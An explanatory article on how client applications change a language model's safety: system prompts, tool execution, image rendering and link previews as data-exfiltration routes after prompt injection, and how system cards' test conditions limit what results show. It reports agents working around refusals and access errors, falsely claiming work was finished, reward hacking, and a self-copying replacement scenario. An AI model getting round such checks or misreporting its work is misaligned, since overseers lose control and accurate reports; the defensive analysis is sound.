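# Why the Same AI Model Has Different Safety Properties in Different Client Applications

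## What a client application adds to a model

A large language model is a trained network that turns an input into text. On its own it cannot open a file, load a web page or send an email. People nearly always use a model through other software, called the client application (or client), such as a web chat, a phone app, a coding tool or a bot in a messaging service. The client assembles the model's input and handles its output. Many clients can use the same model, and a client can also use several models. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, runs on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

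A developer can test a model for safety through its programming interface, which other software uses to send it text and receive text back, without testing any of the products people use. Whether the results hold for a given product depends on what the client does, and clients differ a good deal. It is therefore useful to ask whether they hold for each deployment surface, meaning a specific combination of model, client, settings, data access and users.

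### From the model to the screen

Microsoft's application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot describes how the product handles a request typed in Word. Copilot first searches the files, emails and chats that the user already has permission to see, and adds any relevant text to the request. It also adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives the model before the user's message, on matters such as which language to answer in. The model then receives one long text, of which the user may have written a single line. Its reply is processed again before Word displays the result. Classifiers flag harmful content, Copilot runs security, privacy and compliance checks, and it may retrieve more data or generate commands for the app.

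A client application can also store conversations. In Copilot Chat, a simpler version of the same product, the prompt and response are both recorded in an audit log before the user sees the answer, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*. Some products also have a memory, so information from one conversation, including the model's output, can become part of the model's input in later ones.

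Two clients can give the same model different instructions from the start of a conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the programming interface. Anthropic publishes one core version for current models, which some chats use when web search is off, but it does not publish the versions used when web search is on. An outside tester who uses the programming interface is therefore not testing Claude under the app's instructions and cannot fully reconstruct them.

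A client application also runs the tools that a model requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The client's developer gives the model a list of available operations and the format for each. To use one, the model outputs a structured request that names the tool and its arguments. The client's code runs the operation and sends the result back with the conversation so far, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement. A model's request to delete a file is therefore only text, and the code that receives it determines whether the file is deleted.

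Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, page fetching and code execution, on its own servers, so the programming interface is not always a harmless baseline. A developer who turns these tools on usually gets the reply after the operations have already happened. Below, "raw response" means a response with these tools off.

Rendering, the step that turns the model's text into what the user sees, can make the client contact outside servers. Suppose a reply contains an image link, which is a short piece of markup with the web address of a picture. In a raw response, the link is just text and nothing happens. A client that displays images, however, requests the picture from the server at that address without the user clicking anything. The model and its output are the same in both cases, but in the second the user's browser has contacted a third party. Email marketers have long relied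 on this behaviour, putting an invisible image in a message to learn whether the recipient has opened it.

A web address can also carry private information. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), so whoever runs the server can read any private information in an address, even when the visible chat contains nothing sensitive. OpenAI therefore checks an address before its product loads it automatically, meaning without a decision by the user. Depending on the result, the product loads the address, shows a warning or directs the agent to another site. An earlier check of this sort was added to the ChatGPT client in December 2023. The front end called it before rendering an image, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023).

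### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Private information usually gets into a web address through prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if they came from the user. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the person using the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker's text enters someone else's session. That text can come from a web page, an email, a shared document or a tool result. The indirect form matters most here because the client determines which of those sources the model reads.

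The weakness arises because the client joins the user's request and the outside material into the single long text described above, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits the same mixing of trusted commands with untrusted data. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which people trick a model directly into producing something embarrassing or forbidden. He argues that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem, although the data at risk belongs to their own users.

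Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safety training leads ChatGPT to refuse in most of the attacks OpenAI knows of. But attackers have moved from blunt commands to something closer to social engineering, with plausible office language and a plausible reason for the request. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked 50% of the time when tested with a particular user request. This result can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's general failure rate, but it shows that refusal is not dependable.

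A successful injection does not by itself cause harm. Microsoft classes it as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as an action the user did not intend or the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it (data exfiltration). The data can leave through an image that loads automatically, a link the user clicks, or a tool that can write to a public place.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of the three things such a theft requires: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A system that combines all three is open to attack. His fourteen examples of the problem in real products run from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent, in February 2025. They include Slack, Google's NotebookLM and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone.

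A client can supply every part of the trifecta without any change to the model. Willison discussed one example, ordinary Claude chat, in July 2026 (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). Its memories of past conversations are the private data. Its tool for opening web pages provides the other two parts, since a page can contain hostile text and a request for a page can carry information out. Anthropic restricts which addresses the tool may open, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a gap that exposed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed it by stopping the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. If a developer uses the same model through a programming interface without memory, tools or private data, an attacker has nothing to steal and no way to send information out.

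Copilot Chat uses the same orchestrator, the software that coordinates prompts and responses, as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Unlike Microsoft 365 Copilot, though, it cannot retrieve an organisation's files, emails or chats on its own. The user has to paste or upload them, have them open in the browser, or use an agent that has access. The product a company buys therefore largely determines whether the model can reach its private data. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a data-leak vulnerability, since fixed (CVE-2025-32711), which Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), interpreted as another example of the trifecta.

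Vendors have mostly fixed such leaks by blocking the routes data can leave through, without making the model less susceptible to injections. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Willison covered in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits outgoing network requests, but OpenAI states that it does not keep injections out of the content ChatGPT processes. Users may therefore still get wrong or manipulated answers.

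### Two places where the client matters

A client application can change a model's output by changing its input. It can also leave the output unchanged and change what happens as a result of it. These two effects are easy to confuse, and they require different evidence.

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, gave an example of the first in July 2025. An update to upstream code reactivated outdated instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's account that the update was live for 16 hours and that the company found the responsible lines by experiment, including an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes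 "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That explanation is convenient for a company that sells the model, and a bit too simple. The instructions and the model produced the behaviour together, and a different model might not have produced the same posts from the same lines.

Even the way a client describes a tool can change how the model uses it. Anthropic has trained Claude on specific formats for common operations, such as running commands and editing files, and reports that Claude calls tools in these formats more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

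The image link is the plainest case of the second effect. Both fit into one expression:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(harmful output given exposure) × P(the client turns that output into an effect)

Exposure means that the model encounters content that could trigger unsafe behavior. An assistant that reads every incoming email has far more exposure than a chat that sees only what its user types. A model-level evaluation roughly measures the middle factor, under the tester's own instructions and tools, and the client determines the last factor.

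The risk from the same model can depend heavily on how the client handles links. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model emits a harmful link in 1 of every 100 exposures. If the client blocks such links, none are opened. If it displays them and 10% of users click, a harmful link is opened in 1 of every 1,000 exposures. If it loads them automatically, that rises to 1 in every 100.

| Client (illustrative) | Harmful link, per exposure | Link takes effect | Harm, per exposure |
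|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the link | 1 in 100 | never | 0 |
| Needs a click | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loads it automatically | 1 in 100 | always | 1 in 100 |

If one conversation in 10,000 contains hostile content, ten million conversations will include 1,000 exposures and, at a rate of 1 in 100, produce 10 harmful links. The client that loads links automatically leaks data ten times, the one that requires a click leaks about once, and the one that blocks links never leaks. Testing the model alone would have given the same rate of 1 harmful link per 100 exposures for all three clients.

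The expression's arithmetic is correct, but its factors are not fixed. Clients also change the middle factor through their instructions and tools. Microsoft, for example, uses specially designed system prompts because they make a successful injection less likely. It calls such measures probabilistic and contrasts them with deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model produces. Only a deterministic measure can justify a zero in the table, and only for the route it covers. A client that blocks image links may still have a tool that sends email, which needs a separate calculation.

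Attackers can also retry. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

Some measurements of the last factor suggest that human approval is not a strong barrier. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures from a test of its coding tool, Claude Code, in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session where a clearly dangerous command was swapped into one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode, which replaces most of those prompts with automated checks, would have blocked 89% of the same actions. The last factor is therefore about 0.86 with human approval and 0.11 with auto mode. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded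 against three Claude models in auto mode. This is a strong result for the model and the client together, but it cannot show how much each contributed, and it does not carry over to Claude in a client without auto mode. Willison, who reported both sets of figures, wanted more independent confirmation.

The client matters much less for some harms. If the danger comes from a person reading the text, as with instructions for making a weapon, almost any client that shows the text creates the same danger, and the results of testing whether the model refuses will generalize fairly well across products. The client matters more once the system can send email, change code or make purchases. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that tool access and delegated authority are often stronger predictors of risk than model size.

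Engineers in other safety-critical fields write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A British defence standard cited by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, requires a safety case to show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that a safety case covers a system's whole life, from the start of development to decommissioning. Researchers disagree about how far a model can have a safety case apart from any product. But a client that starts loading images or gains a memory has changed the environment, so an argument written before the update needs to be reviewed even if the model is the same.

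## Finding out what a model's safety evaluations covered

The evidence for a safety argument usually starts with a system card, the report a developer publishes on its tests and safeguards when it releases a model or product. Cards are long, with 212 pages for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) according to VentureBeat, and 319 for Claude Fable 5 four months later according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). Someone who wants to know about a product should read how the developer ran each test before looking at the score, because the same score can come from a model alone or from one with a full set of filters around it.

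The details to look for are the interface, system prompt, tools, filters, and any stored memory the testers used, and how much reasoning the model could do before answering. It also matters whether they tested the shipped product or a setup that resembles it.

### Cards for models and cards for products

Most cards are named after a model, but some cover a product. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1, among others. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* from July 2025 covers an agent with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and connections to services such as Google Drive. It includes a section on mitigations specific to that product.

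A developer can also extend an existing card to cover a new product. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model. In November, OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models in ChatGPT Work, Codex (its coding agent) and the programming interface (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the release, but readers have to work out which results apply to each of these three places. Occasionally a card leaves out a version that its name seems to include. For example, the GPT-5.4 Thinking card did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

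Many agent products have no published safety results of their own. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 deployed agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Many of these products run on models that do have a model card, so a vendor may well give that card to a buyer who asks for safety evidence.

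### What the testers switched on

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses an unusual amount about its test conditions, which vary between sections of the card.

| Tests in the GPT-6 Astra card | Conditions | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content and jailbreaks | No production safeguards | The model's own refusals |
| Users under 18 | Teen protections on | The model with those protections |
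| Honesty about its own work | No standard developer prompt | The model without the instructions in OpenAI's own apps |
| Office tasks on a computer or in a browser | With and without a confirmation policy | The effect of one set of instructions |
| Simulated coding tasks | Internal Codex traffic | Codex as OpenAI's staff use it |

OpenAI runs the content tests without the safeguards to check that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough by itself. The results therefore probably understate the protection in ChatGPT, where classifiers make it much harder to get harmful help. OpenAI also picked test conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

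It is less clear which safeguards carry over to another company's app. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger models in GPT-5.6, the previous model family, come with classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. Safeguards like these run alongside the model, so they can protect outside apps too. A check on which images a chat window loads is part of that window, so it doesn't protect other apps. The security vendor NeuralTrust therefore seems only partly right in arguing that OpenAI had moved its safety case for GPT-5.6 from the model to the surrounding software, and that anyone who builds agents must rebuild equivalent controls as a result.

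OpenAI ran the honesty tests, by contrast, without the developer prompt that all its own products include to prevent behaviour such as falsely reporting that work is finished or verified. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made such false reports four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning effort. An independent coding tool doesn't have that prompt unless its developer writes a similar one, so the published rates apply better to such a tool than to Codex.

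For the office tasks, OpenAI published results with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model must stop and ask the user. Users get this policy by default. The testers placed each model in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

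So a few paragraphs of instructions made a large difference for one model and very little for its successor. Without the policy, the small GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than Sol (19.7% against 18.8%), and with it, slightly better (7.2% against 8.0%). The gaps are narrow and may be noise, but a company that chose between the two using the figures without the policy would pick the model that did worse in the default setup, which includes it. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which were 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. Asking for permission before a purchase is a fairly simple rule, but before a model can ask about a disclosure, it has to notice that an ordinary-looking email contains something private, which is harder.

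OpenAI says developers who use the API can replace the default confirmation policy with their own. Two apps on the same model may therefore ask for approval at different points, and OpenAI's second set of figures applies only to apps whose policy is close to the default.

Two tests of the same behaviour can give different results. In the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions. Two months later, in the office tasks, which OpenAI designed to be adversarial, the same model made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time with the confirmation policy in place. Someone who had read only the July card would have expected a much lower rate. However, the scores measure slightly different things, and OpenAI notes that comparison figures may come from later versions of a model.

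Evaluations also differ in how much reasoning the model does. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most usage is at that setting. It runs capability tests at the highest. Many of the alignment results in the Astra card are for maximum effort. Someone chatting in a fast mode and a programmer who leaves an agent working overnight are at different ends of this range.

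Some published results come from a configuration that ordinary users cannot get. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks from known software flaws, but OpenAI says its results reflect a special form of access called Daybreak Blue and "not the default production configuration". That is the right test for estimating what the model can do, but the score overstates what a ChatGPT subscriber can get out of it.

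OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary published with the Astra card, omits most of these conditions. It reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injections, which the card supports, but readers have to check the card to find out which safeguards were in use.

### Tests that come close to a shipped product

OpenAI also tests models on real conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, deleted the last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and used automatic labelling to look for violations. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated the previous model in the same way and compared the violation rates with those in that model's real replies. The rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.2.

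This deals with one weakness of hand-picked test questions, since the conversations are close to what people really type. It leaves out people who do not share their data for model improvement, and conversations with images. It counts the model's outputs, so it doesn't show how many a filter would have caught or what the client would have done with them.

The Astra card applies the same idea to Codex, using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for misaligned behaviour of severity 3 or above. The comparison is useful because the tasks are real engineering work in Codex, but OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company.

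One test in the card includes Auto-review, a safety feature of the Codex product in which a second model checks certain commands and can block them. OpenAI started each test run just after such a refusal and watched what the main model did next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra doesn't try to get around this kind of block, but the test doesn't cover coding tools that block no commands, where the first dangerous command would run.

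A related test put obstacles in the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran this test without its system-level controls. It believes many of those controls would have stopped the attempts, which is plausible but was not tested here.

OpenAI measured whether its agents contact unrelated agents without being asked to, and Astra rarely tried. The card states that these measurements don't cover agents that belong to the same user and run in the same Codex session, although OpenAI had seen such agents communicate with each other in internal testing. A company that runs several Codex agents side by side would want results for this case.

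### Prompt-injection results by product

Cards come closest to reporting by product in their prompt injection results, because attackers need a route into the model and each product has different routes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the GPT-5.6 figures from an August update. The table lists them alongside later OpenAI results and Anthropic's.

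| Model and setup | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
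| Claude Opus 5, browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's attacks | average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's attacks | average | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Some rows give an attack's average success rate, while others give the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

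The Opus 4.6 rows show most clearly that one model's results can vary widely between setups. In a constrained coding environment, every attack failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, more than three quarters of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that rate, but it stayed above half. A developer who quoted the coding figure for a product that clicks through websites would badly mislead its customers. Several newer models have been released since Opus 4.6, so the gap between these results matters more than the exact rates.

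These rows also show that repeated attempts can't be treated as independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach 78.6% after about eight tries, but in the test it took 200. Attacks probably succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and nearly always fail in others, in which case the average would describe neither group well. A company would benefit from asking which scenarios failed and whether they resemble its own use.

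Anthropic's newer results are much better. The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software, and the browser result supports that, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The description is also limited to Anthropic's software, and another company's browser agent would feed the model web pages in its own way.

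OpenAI's two sets of results for the same models are harder to reconcile. On attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, the success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, about an eighteenfold improvement. On 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected across coding, tool use and computer use, the improvement was only about threefold. At a 0.21% success rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so repetition alone doesn't explain the 8.5%. One possible reason is that OpenAI also used GPT-Red in training, and a model may learn to resist one attacker's style better than attacks in general. For a product that strangers will attack, the Gray Swan figure is safer to plan with.

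Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% both come from Gray Swan after 15 attempts, but they are comparable only if the two models faced the same attacks with equivalent tools and safeguards. OpenAI says it submitted a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

OpenAI no longer reports separate scores for attacks through connected services and attacks through function calls. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 for connected services and 0.910 for function calls. NeuralTrust singled out the function-call score because most agents act through function calls. OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card on the grounds that recent models have saturated them. That is a fair reason to retire a benchmark, but developers who build on function calls now have only a single average across attack routes.

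The GPT-5.6 figures count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments. As TechRepublic points out, they don't measure the chance that a given product will leak data. The other percentages don't measure that chance either.

### Why answers say little about actions

Many published safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it thinks or how it would act, without giving it anything to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such results tell us little about the same model once software around it lets it act. One of the paper's examples, from the TrustLLM benchmark, tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. A wrong choice would be worrying, but a correct one gives little assurance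 about how the model will behave when it can act.

The argument relies on construct validity, a concept from psychology. A questionnaire about extraversion is only useful if it has construct validity, meaning that people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way. For a safety questionnaire to have it, two assumptions must hold. The model's answers must predict what it does when a scaffold (the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools) turns its outputs into actions. The model must also behave similarly enough across real situations for a sample of them to represent the rest.

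The paper focuses on the first assumption and describes four ways an agent differs from a model that answers questions. The agent's inputs are longer and messier. It outputs commands rather than choosing between options. It interacts with an environment, so each step changes what it sees next. The scaffold organises its reasoning and planning, which may lead it to a different decision.

The paper illustrates the difference in inputs with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short text saying that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then is asked whether it will. In the agent version, the model receives a stream of office material: colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about an upgrade, a fire safety policy and a folder with deployment instructions. The agent would have to work out from the email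 that it is the one being replaced, and nobody mentions a dilemma or asks it a yes-or-no question.

Asking a model what it would do has a further weakness, because the answer is a prediction about its own behaviour. The model may be bad at such predictions, or it may have learned what a good answer looks like. People have both problems too, but we can usually compare a person's answer with some record of their conduct.

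The argument is strong against the broad claims implied by some of these benchmarks' titles, which refer to trustworthiness or ethics in general. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young don't object to every use of a questionnaire, since one can directly test, for example, whether a model can predict human moral judgements. Their argument also doesn't establish whether agents are more or less safe than their answers suggest. An agent might be safer, for instance because it misses the opportunity among all the emails. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the matter an open empirical question. Experiments that keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold are the way to settle it.

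This criticism applies less to the newest system cards than to the benchmarks. OpenAI scores its office tasks on what the model does in the software, and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers coding and computer-use agents as well as prompt injection. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Tests like these still rest on the second assumption. A model that behaves well in an artificial office may behave differently in a real one, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested.

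Rankings by model have the same limits. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Differences that large probably reflect something about the models, but the ranking covers only Gray Swan's tests and does not give the rate for Codex, Claude Code or any other product with its own instructions and checks.

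Users' experience outside the tests can be quite different. About a week earlier, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had reviewed the top-ranked model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the model "pretty misaligned" and warns users about reward hacking, where a model satisfies the letter of a task in a way its user did not want. Both assessments could be right, because Gray Swan counted cheating in fixed scenarios, while Mowshowitz collected impressions from people with many different tasks and clients, including those annoyed enough to complain.

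### Differences that come from instructions

Instructions in a client, Codex, recently changed a safety-relevant behaviour. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to tell the user about an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reports that instructions it added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. This is a reasonable fix for Codex users, but a developer who connects the same model to a different coding tool gets the tendency without the added instructions, and has to write similar ones and test whether they work there.

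Instructions can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, in some circumstances it more often follows system prompt instructions to assert things it knows to be false. An honesty score from a test with a neutral prompt would therefore overstate the honesty of a sales bot whose owner has told it to praise a product whatever the customer asks.

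The Grok posts of July 2025 are another example, if xAI was right to blame the system prompt. In that case, the same model would have behaved normally in another client, and someone could have checked this by giving it the same posts to answer there. Without that comparison, the explanation is credible but supported only by the company's own account.

### Differences that come from filters

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos. A reader of their shared card has to check which of the two the testers used for each dangerous capability. The choice seems to matter much less for prompt injection. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, older versions that were also one model with two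 sets of safeguards, scored 2.6% and 2.8% on Gray Swan's attacks. Similar scores are to be expected, since filters for biology and hacking aren't designed to stop prompt injection.

The product can also interfere with a capability test. In one trial, teams of biologists working with Mythos 5.2 had significant operational problems that came from particular product surfaces and tools, not necessarily from the model, according to a passage from the card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The same model might have produced more worrying results with a better interface.

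It is easy to attribute a bad test result to missing filters without evidence. In November 2026 NPR reported on a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which seven chatbots answered questions about how to vote. About one in three of Claude's answers in October was wrong or out of date. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. This could well be true, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version, so the case does not establish a difference between the two. Testers who expect such a reply can test both versions from the start.

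xAI's image generator shows a difference that had nothing to do with how the model behaves. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people, the company restricted image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. Reporters found that the separate Grok app still made images for people who paid nothing. Someone who checked the restriction on X would have found that it worked, and would have been wrong to assume the same of the app.

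### Differences that come from the test setup

Sometimes scores differ because of the test setup, not the product. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. The test measures ability, not safety, but the gap of nearly 30 points shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 99.9% for the older model. The drop from that score to its successor's 70.3% is far more likely to reflect a difference in setup than a collapse in ability between September and November.

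Cards can also contain simple mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The model itself had not changed. Anyone who copies a figure from a card into a safety argument should note the date and recheck the change log before relying on it.

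## Checking what a client displays and fetches automatically

Even an accurate system card doesn't show whether a particular app loads the web addresses in a model's replies. An assessor can often find out without the vendor's help, because every request the app makes leaves a trace on the server that receives it.

### Why displaying an image sends a message

To display an image from an outside server, a client sends that server the image's full address, including any private data that a prompt injection got the model to put there. The server receives the data even if no image exists at that address.

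Developers often call such requests read-only because loading a page normally changes nothing on the website. The blog post *The Read-Only Lie* (2026) objects to this label for AI agents because the address still sends information out. A permission screen that describes an agent's web access as read-only may therefore mislead users into thinking the agent can't send out their data.

Link previews can also leak data. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, software loads the page, and the app shows its title, description and thumbnail under the message. This was a fairly minor privacy issue when people wrote the links themselves. But if a model writes the link after a prompt injection, loading the preview sends out whatever the model put in the address before anyone opens the link.

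One address doesn't hold much data. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the developer documentation for the tool Claude uses to open web pages, gives a maximum of 250 characters, which is enough for a name, an employer and a password but not for a contract. More requests can carry more data, so Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, suggested in 2023 that ChatGPT should display only a handful of images per reply. Even a short leak can expose a whole document, because some file services create links that let anyone who has them download a file.

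### Who makes the request

When a web chat displays an image, the user's browser usually requests it. The website can send the browser a content security policy, which lists the sources the page may load images from. The browser then refuses images from any other source, whatever the model writes. Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023 to stop its chatbot Bing Chat from loading images in general, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Outsiders can inspect such a policy because the site sends it to every visitor. A phone or desktop app doesn't automatically follow the website's policy, so its developer has to build in an equivalent.

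When Slack previews a link, Slack's own server makes the request. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* describes how Rehberger posted a link to his own site through a Slack app, and the site's log recorded a visit from Slack's preview software. Because the reader's laptop never contacts the site, neither a browser policy nor a company firewall that watches employees' computers can stop the request. The bot's developer can stop it with two settings in each message, one for links and one for media, but Slack previews links from users and apps by default.

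Anthropic's servers retrieve the pages for Claude's fetch tool, so the protection has to be a rule on those servers or a setting that the developer sends with the request. Anthropic can change the server rule once, without waiting for users to update their apps.

| What happens | Who requests the address | What can stop the request |
|---|---|---|
| A web chat displays an image | The user's browser | A content security policy, or a check before display |
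| A phone or desktop app displays an image | The app | A check in that app, or a server that removes the address first |
| Slack previews a link | Slack's server | The preview settings in the bot's message |
| Claude's fetch tool opens a page | Anthropic's server | A rule on that server, or the developer's settings |
| The user clicks a link | The user's browser | A warning, or a server that removes the link first |

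### ChatGPT's check and the apps that lacked it

OpenAI's first check on image addresses had this problem. In April 2023, Rehberger emailed the company to report that images in ChatGPT's replies could send data to outside servers. He used email because OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time, and he recalls little interest in a fix.

In December 2023, Rehberger demonstrated the leak on a volunteer, and his server received details of the conversation. By the next day, the web app had begun sending an image's address to OpenAI's server for a safety check before displaying the image. The server classified Rehberger's address as unsafe, so the app didn't load the image.

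The iPhone app had no such check. OpenAI's server could check an address for any client, but the client had to send the request and act on the result. Embrace The Red pointed out that OpenAI would therefore have to add the fix to each app separately. Willison also noted that the iPhone app was still exposed and called the solution "half-baked".

Rehberger thought that a check on OpenAI's servers would be better, since all clients would benefit. He guessed that the company had avoided this to keep replies fast. ChatGPT shows a reply while the model is still writing it, and a server that checks addresses first would have to hold back part of the text for a moment. That short delay seems worth accepting to cover every app.

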